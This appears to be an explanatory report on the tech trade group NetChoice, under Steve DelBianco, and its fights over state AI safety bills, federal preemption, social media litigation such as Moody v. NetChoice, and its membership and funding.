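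The first major dispute was over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. It would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not cause critical harm, such as mass deaths from a chemical or biological weapon. NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. They objected that it regulated developing models instead of misusing them, and called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used a model to cause mass casualties. The objection about misuse is the stronger one, because a developer cannot fully control what other people do with a model. Calling the harms theoretical is a weak objection, since the bill was meant to prevent the first such case. Newsom vetoed the bill.

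California then passed a narrower law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. These are risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. To meet opponents' objections, legislators had removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

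NetChoice does not seem to have taken a public position on SB 53. On the day Governor Newsom signed it, Lilly (2025) asked him on NetChoice's behalf to veto five other bills, in *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*. The absence of SB 53 from that request is not evidence that NetChoice accepted it, because it was too late to ask for a veto.

NetChoice opposed New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025, its director of policy, Patrick Hedger, told Governor Kathy Hochul in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025) that the bill would add to the patchwork of state laws and make developers liable for misuse they could not predict. He compared this to blaming a carmaker when a driver speeds. The comparison is incomplete, since carmakers do have to answer for unsafe designs, and the bill called for reasonable protections against foreseeable misuse. Hedger also argued that making companies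 describe how they reduce harm is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. NetChoice made a similar objection in November 2026, when it sued the state over warning messages that websites would have to display (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*).

Hedger's letter concerned the bill as the legislature first passed it. That version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Hochul proposed replacement text almost identical to California's law. The amended version she signed that December takes effect in January 2027 and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million.

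NetChoice (2026) was more specific about Illinois's SB 315. Amy Bos, its vice president of government affairs, asked Governor JB Pritzker in June to veto the bill or at least strike its requirement for annual independent audits starting in 2028. Bos wrote that there were no accepted standards for auditing the safety of frontier models and no system for certifying auditors, yet companies could face penalties of up to $3 million. This is a serious practical objection, although a legal deadline could encourage people to develop standards and train auditors. Pritzker signed the bill in July with the audits included. Bos's fallback request suggests that the audits troubled NetChoice more than the disclosure rules did, though she did not endorse the rest of the bill.

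### The case for state action

The best argument for state AI laws is that Congress has not passed a national one. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) opposed blocking the states while Congress seemed unable to act. Writing on behalf of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, Steyer (2025) pointed out in *Comment on Executive Order* that seatbelt requirements and smoking bans began as state laws. States can try a rule on a small scale, and Congress can later adopt the version that works.

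The patchwork objection is also weaker for frontier AI than it was for sales tax. A small shop faced 9,600 tax jurisdictions, while the strictest frontier AI rules apply to a few very large companies in three states. New York took most of its law's text from California's, but the laws can still differ, as Illinois's audits show.

NetChoice's side has a good reply, similar to DelBianco's objection in 2012 that states would be taxing businesses that had "no vote, and no voice" there. A developer is unlikely to build a separate frontier model for each state, so a strict law in California or New York can determine what people elsewhere get, even though they did not elect the legislators who wrote it.

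### NetChoice's requests to the federal government

In 2025 NetChoice applauded a House committee for advancing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1, according to a letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). NetChoice later asked for a pause while Congress wrote a national framework. It also praised the executive order against state AI laws that President Trump signed in December 2025. A bipartisan House draft followed in June 2026, but leading members of both parties criticized it harshly (Fortune, 2026).

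The executive order told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The theory is that a state cannot force a company to mislead its customers. The commission proposed a policy statement in July 2026, and NetChoice (2026) responded on July 31 in comments signed by Hedger.

Hedger supported the administration's goal but thought the statement could not achieve it. The statement would not have the force of law, the ban on deception contains no express preemption clause, and courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers. A company that relied on the statement could still lose in state court, while one that followed state law could face a federal investigation. Hedger asked the commission to recommend that Congress pass a national standard with an express preemption clause.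 Until then, he wanted companies that followed state law in good faith to be protected from federal action.

Hedger also asked the commission to exempt good-faith safety measures, such as a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack, and to apply its accuracy rules only where a company presents its product as factual. He argued that the First Amendment restricts federal control of AI outputs as much as state control, and warned against making the federal government "a 51st jurisdiction of competing interests".

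### One national rule or lighter regulation?

NetChoice often asks for rules that are both uniform and light. In October 2025, NetChoice (2025) praised the administration's plan for a "consistent, light-touch national framework" on AI. It also wants a national privacy law that would override state laws. For scooter sharing and home rentals, it supports statewide standards in place of city rules and opposes limits on the number of scooters or rental days.

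The two aims conflict when a national rule would add to companies' obligations, and DelBianco and NetChoice have then usually chosen the lighter burden. Amazon wanted a national framework for sales tax in 2012, but DelBianco opposed the bill that would have created one. The ten-year moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws before Congress had agreed on a replacement. The FTC comments are the clearest recent example, because NetChoice asked the agency to narrow its own rules and to protect companies that obeyed state rules.

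Lighter regulation of online business is therefore a more consistent aim than preemption, which is often a way to achieve it. But NetChoice has supported some rules, including laws against deceptive spyware, and DelBianco welcomed federal scrutiny of the Realtors when their rules kept online brokers out. In 2012 he told senators that if they insisted on a sales tax law, he would want it to include an exemption for small businesses, minimum requirements for simpler state taxes, and fair procedures for settling disputes.

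## Whom does NetChoice represent, and how has it changed under him?

When DelBianco began running NetChoice, it was a loose alliance. eBay's spokesman, Kevin Pursglove, told InternetNews in 2002 that it was "not necessarily a trade association" but something more "ad hoc", with no fee schedule. In 2024 NetChoice took in $22.6 million. Pluribus News, which covers state politics, has called it the technology industry's "litigator-in-chief" because of its many lawsuits against states.

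### The members

By 2002 two wine industry groups, the Wine Institute and the American Vintners Association, had joined the founding members. Wineries wanted to ship to customers in other states, and NetChoice says it later joined a brief in the Supreme Court case that struck down Michigan's ban on such shipments.

By 2011, NetChoice's members included Yahoo and Verisign as well as eBay. Social media companies had joined by November 2024, when NetChoice sued California over a law on children's feeds. The *Cleland Declaration*, a statement by Bartlett Cleland, now NetChoice's general counsel, for the first round of that case, lists Meta, Snap, Pinterest and Nextdoor alongside Amazon, Google, Netflix, Airbnb and PayPal.

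In January 2026 the members also included OpenAI, Discord, Duolingo and the bank JPMorgan Chase. eBay and Orbitz, the two best-known founders, still belonged. Several members, including Orbitz, Hotels.com and Vrbo, are Expedia brands, so NetChoice represents fewer separate companies than it lists.

OpenAI probably joined between November 2024 and January 2026. Cleland did not list it as a member, though he did not claim to name every member.

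Google's membership is less clear. The January 2026 membership list omitted Google but included two other companies owned by its parent, Alphabet, the driverless taxi operator Waymo and the delivery drone maker Wing. But Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, its list of the groups it funded most heavily in 2025, includes NetChoice. MediaPost's *Tech Group Seeks To Block Minnesota Social Media Warning Mandate* still described NetChoice as representing Google in 2026, though reporters sometimes reuse old descriptions. Google was therefore almost certainly paying NetChoice in 2025, and there is no good evidence that it has left since.

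### Revenue and the Internet Association

NetChoice's revenue barely changed in the late 2010s, then rose more than tenfold in two years. The figures through 2023 come from ProPublica's *Netchoice*, a summary of the group's tax filings.

| Year | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.7 million |
| 2018 | $1.5 million |
| 2019 | $2.2 million |
| 2020 | $3.2 million |
| 2021 | $14.6 million |
| 2022 | $34.1 million |
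| 2023 | $15.3 million |
| 2024 | $22.6 million |

One possible reason is the collapse of a rival. The Internet Association had been the main lobbying group for large internet companies, but those companies increasingly disagreed about antitrust. Yelp, for instance, depended on Google's search results and wanted regulators to restrain Google. Axios' *Scoop* reported in November 2021 that Microsoft and Uber were leaving the association, whose influence had waned partly because it did not work on competition issues. The association closed at the end of that year. Bloomberg Law reporter Isaiah Poritz said in a 2024 Marketplace radio interview, *How NetChoice became Big Tech's ally against social media regulation*, that NetChoice had partly filled the gap.

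The closure may help explain the 2022 increase, but it came too late to explain the 2021 increase, when NetChoice's revenue more than quadrupled. That year NetChoice began its two largest free-speech cases, against Florida and Texas, which are a likelier cause. At least some of the new money was for litigation. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit finances, records a 2022 payment of $518,750 from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade association, for "cooperative efforts on platform litigation". Large legal bills rise and fall with the cases, so they could also explain why revenue fell by more than half in 2023.

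Little of the extra money went to DelBianco. His reported pay was $442,941 in 2020 and $425,958 in 2023. In 2022 NetChoice spent $31.6 million, including about $2 million on pay for its executives and staff.

DelBianco's change of title is hard to date. He was still executive director in October 2005. The tax filing for 2020 lists him as president, and by October 2024 Cause IQ listed him as president and chief executive. NetChoice's history doesn't show when the title changed, because it uses "president" even for events from the group's first years.

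### *Moody v. NetChoice*

NetChoice had gone to court before 2021. It sued Maine in 2009 over a law on children's data, which the state repealed the next year, and it later fought state sales tax laws. American courts allow an association to sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could have sued on its own, so a company can challenge a law without suing in its own name.

In May 2021 Florida passed SB 7072, which prohibited large social media companies from banning political candidates and limited how they could treat posts by or about candidates. It also protected "journalistic enterprises". The first version exempted any company that owned a theme park in Florida. Supporters accused the platforms of silencing conservatives.

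NetChoice and CCIA sued on First Amendment grounds, comparing social media platforms to newspapers. The government cannot make a newspaper print a politician's reply, because choosing which articles and letters to print is a form of speech. A social media company also selects and ranks other people's posts under its own rules, so the two groups argued that a state changes what the company says when it forces it to carry or promote certain posts.

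Judge Robert Hinkle blocked most of the law that June, and the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, largely agreed in 2022. A few months later the Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, upheld a similar Texas law and ruled that the First Amendment does not protect this kind of moderation. The Supreme Court took both cases to settle the conflict.

In July 2024, the Court threw out both appeals rulings, so NetChoice's *Litigation Center* is only partly right to list the result as a win. The Court did so because NetChoice and CCIA had brought "facial" challenges, which ask a court to strike down a law as a whole, not only as it applies to particular companies or services. To win a facial challenge on free-speech grounds, a challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The lower courts had concentrated on feeds like Facebook's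 and had not considered how the laws affected services such as private messaging.

But the majority also accepted NetChoice's more important argument, that the First Amendment protects how companies choose posts for their main feeds, and said Texas could not interfere with those choices to get a different balance of opinions. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm on the plaintiffs' side, called this a significant endorsement of arguments it had long made, and acknowledged that the two cases had gone back for more evidence.

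The Florida case is heading for trial. Hinkle refused in June 2026 to decide it for either side on the written evidence, Masnick and Gellis reported in *ccia*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt. Florida had argued that algorithms choose the posts most likely to keep people on a site, so no editor is speaking. Hinkle answered that people write the standards the algorithms apply and keep a great deal of material off the platforms. He also found one provision "literally impossible" to obey because it barred platforms from placing a candidate's posts above or below any others.

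His answer does not cover feeds that respond only to a user's behavior and follow no content standards. The Supreme Court left open whether the First Amendment protects those feeds, and the question matters more as companies use AI to select more of what users see.

### A mixed record in court

Most of NetChoice's later cases concern children. States have passed laws that make social media companies check users' ages, get a parent's consent, or change the design of their feeds for minors. At first NetChoice nearly always won temporary injunctions, which block a law while a case continues but do not decide the case. By September 2024 it had won them in nine of the ten suits it had filed in the previous few years, according to LexisNexis (2024).

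In its review of 2025, NetChoice (2025) counted ten new cases and four permanent injunctions. Three of the injunctions blocked limits on young people's access to social media, in Arkansas, Ohio and Louisiana. The fourth ended a Maryland rule that stopped companies from telling customers that a tax on digital advertising had raised their prices.

Appeals courts have been less receptive to NetChoice's arguments. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let California enforce most of its limits on personalized feeds for minors and blocked only a rule about showing them "like" counts. The Fifth Circuit allowed Mississippi's age-check law to take effect, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that decision but wrote that the law was "likely unconstitutional", which gives NetChoice some reason to expect a better result later.

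In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio and against one of the four permanent injunctions NetChoice had celebrated. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, another collection of Techdirt posts, criticized the judges for relying on selected horror stories and ignoring evidence that social media's effects on children are more complicated. They also linked the decision to a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that let states require age checks on pornography sites. The Sixth Circuit has put its ruling on hold while NetChoice asks the Supreme Court to hear the case. NetChoice previewed its petition in an October filing, arguing that the Ohio law restricts access to "massive quantities" of protected speech (MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026)).

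The Eleventh Circuit has also ruled against NetChoice on this subject. It reversed an order blocking Florida's restrictions on children's social media use, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*. In October 2026 it rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law on users under 16, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law Restricting Under-16-Year-Old Social Media* (2026).

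NetChoice has done better on appeal against laws that control what websites show or say. The Fourth Circuit agreed with NetChoice about Maryland's rule on explaining the tax, and the Fifth Circuit kept the central content restrictions of a Texas children's law blocked. Tennessee is a partial exception, because the Sixth Circuit set aside a lower court's ruling against NetChoice on the state's age-check law.

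On November 13, 2026, NetChoice sued to block New York's law requiring mental health warnings on social media, the kind of suit it has more often won. It argues that the warnings force companies "to speak the state's preferred message" (Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). A federal judge had already blocked a similar law in Colorado.

Two more suits followed within two weeks, and both resemble the cases NetChoice has been losing. One challenges New York's SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). The other challenges a Vermont law that takes effect at the start of 2027 and would make websites estimate users' ages and protect minors from harmful design. NetChoice objects that companies would have to collect sensitive information from adults as well as children, and that the law does not define an adequate age check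 (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*).

### Who runs the lawsuits

Christopher Marchese founded NetChoice's Litigation Center in 2023 and later became vice president for litigation. He is not on NetChoice's current staff list. Paul Taske now directs the center. NetChoice had 19 active lawsuits in 12 states when it promoted Taske to co-director, and 25 when it promoted Marchese.

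As chief executive, DelBianco is responsible for the litigation program, but his public statements do not show whether he chooses the cases or shapes the arguments. When Marchese was promoted, DelBianco said Marchese had turned litigation into "a broader strategic platform" that extended NetChoice's reach with members and start-ups (NetChoice), so the lawsuits are also a way to recruit members.

### Whose views does he voice?

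DelBianco's ICANN testimony came with a disclaimer that his views might not be those of any particular NetChoice member. Such disclaimers are common for associations, but some members have in fact disagreed with him. Amazon supported the 2012 sales tax bill that he opposed. More recently, members have split over the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that would let minors turn off addictive features and require platforms to reduce certain harms to them. OpenAI endorsed the bill in May 2026, according to an announcement from Senator Blackburn's office. Dataconomy reported that Snap and X also support it, while NetChoice opposes it.

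Critics see this as a convenient division of labor. Accountable Tech's *Interested Parties Memorandum* (2024), from a group that campaigns against large platforms, accused companies of "laundering extreme legal theories through NetChoice" to protect their brands. A company can gain from publicly supporting a popular bill while its trade association fights it. But a member that lost an internal argument would look the same to outsiders, and NetChoice does not publish how its members settle disagreements.

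TikTok's departure suggests that pressure from outside the membership can matter too. TikTok joined in 2019, and NetChoice defended it against state bans until shortly before the two parted in May 2024. Two anonymous sources told Politico that NetChoice had removed the company because of pressure from Steve Scalise, the House majority leader. A third, also anonymous, said that NetChoice acted after learning that a House committee planned to investigate firms with ties to TikTok (Tubefilter's *Facing Congressional pressure, an influential advocacy group ends its relationship with TikTok* (2024)). TikTok condemned "brazen efforts" by Congress to intimidate private organizations. NetChoice does not appear to have given a public reason. If the sources were right, NetChoice yielded to congressional pressure even though it goes to court to stop governments from pressuring private companies.

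NetChoice also pays other groups that support its positions. The Intercept reported in April 2024 that NetChoice had given more than $800,000 to organizations that later filed court briefs supporting it. The largest reported gift was $450,000 in 2022 to TechFreedom, a think tank that backed NetChoice in the Texas case. Tax records show another $250,000 for TechFreedom in 2023, and $100,000 for the Competitive Enterprise Institute. In 2024 NetChoice gave $580,000 to Patriot Voices, a conservative group that opposes the Kids Online Safety Act. That was more than three quarters of the group's income, according to Issue One's *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts*.

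NetChoice does not seem to have answered the report about the briefs in detail. It could argue that it funds groups that already agree with it. That is plausible for an established think tank like TechFreedom, but less reassuring for Patriot Voices, which got most of its money from NetChoice. The Supreme Court makes outside groups disclose who paid for a brief, but not who gives them general support, so judges may not know about such grants. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also filed briefs in NetChoice's Arkansas case, so its free-speech arguments have support well beyond the groups on its list of grants.

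Privacy advocates object to NetChoice's legal arguments. In EPIC's *What a privacy organization and Big Tech's lead lobbying group think* (2024), a lawyer for the privacy group said that NetChoice "exists to fight for its Big Tech members" and uses the First Amendment to make them nearly immune from regulation. On the lawyer's reading of NetChoice's briefs, no law that seriously limited how companies collect and use data could survive. NetChoice replies that many of the state laws threaten privacy, because a website cannot check ages without collecting more information about everyone. This is a strong answer on age checks, but it does not address EPIC's complaint about laws that would make companies collect less data. On those laws, NetChoice falls back on its call for a national privacy law.
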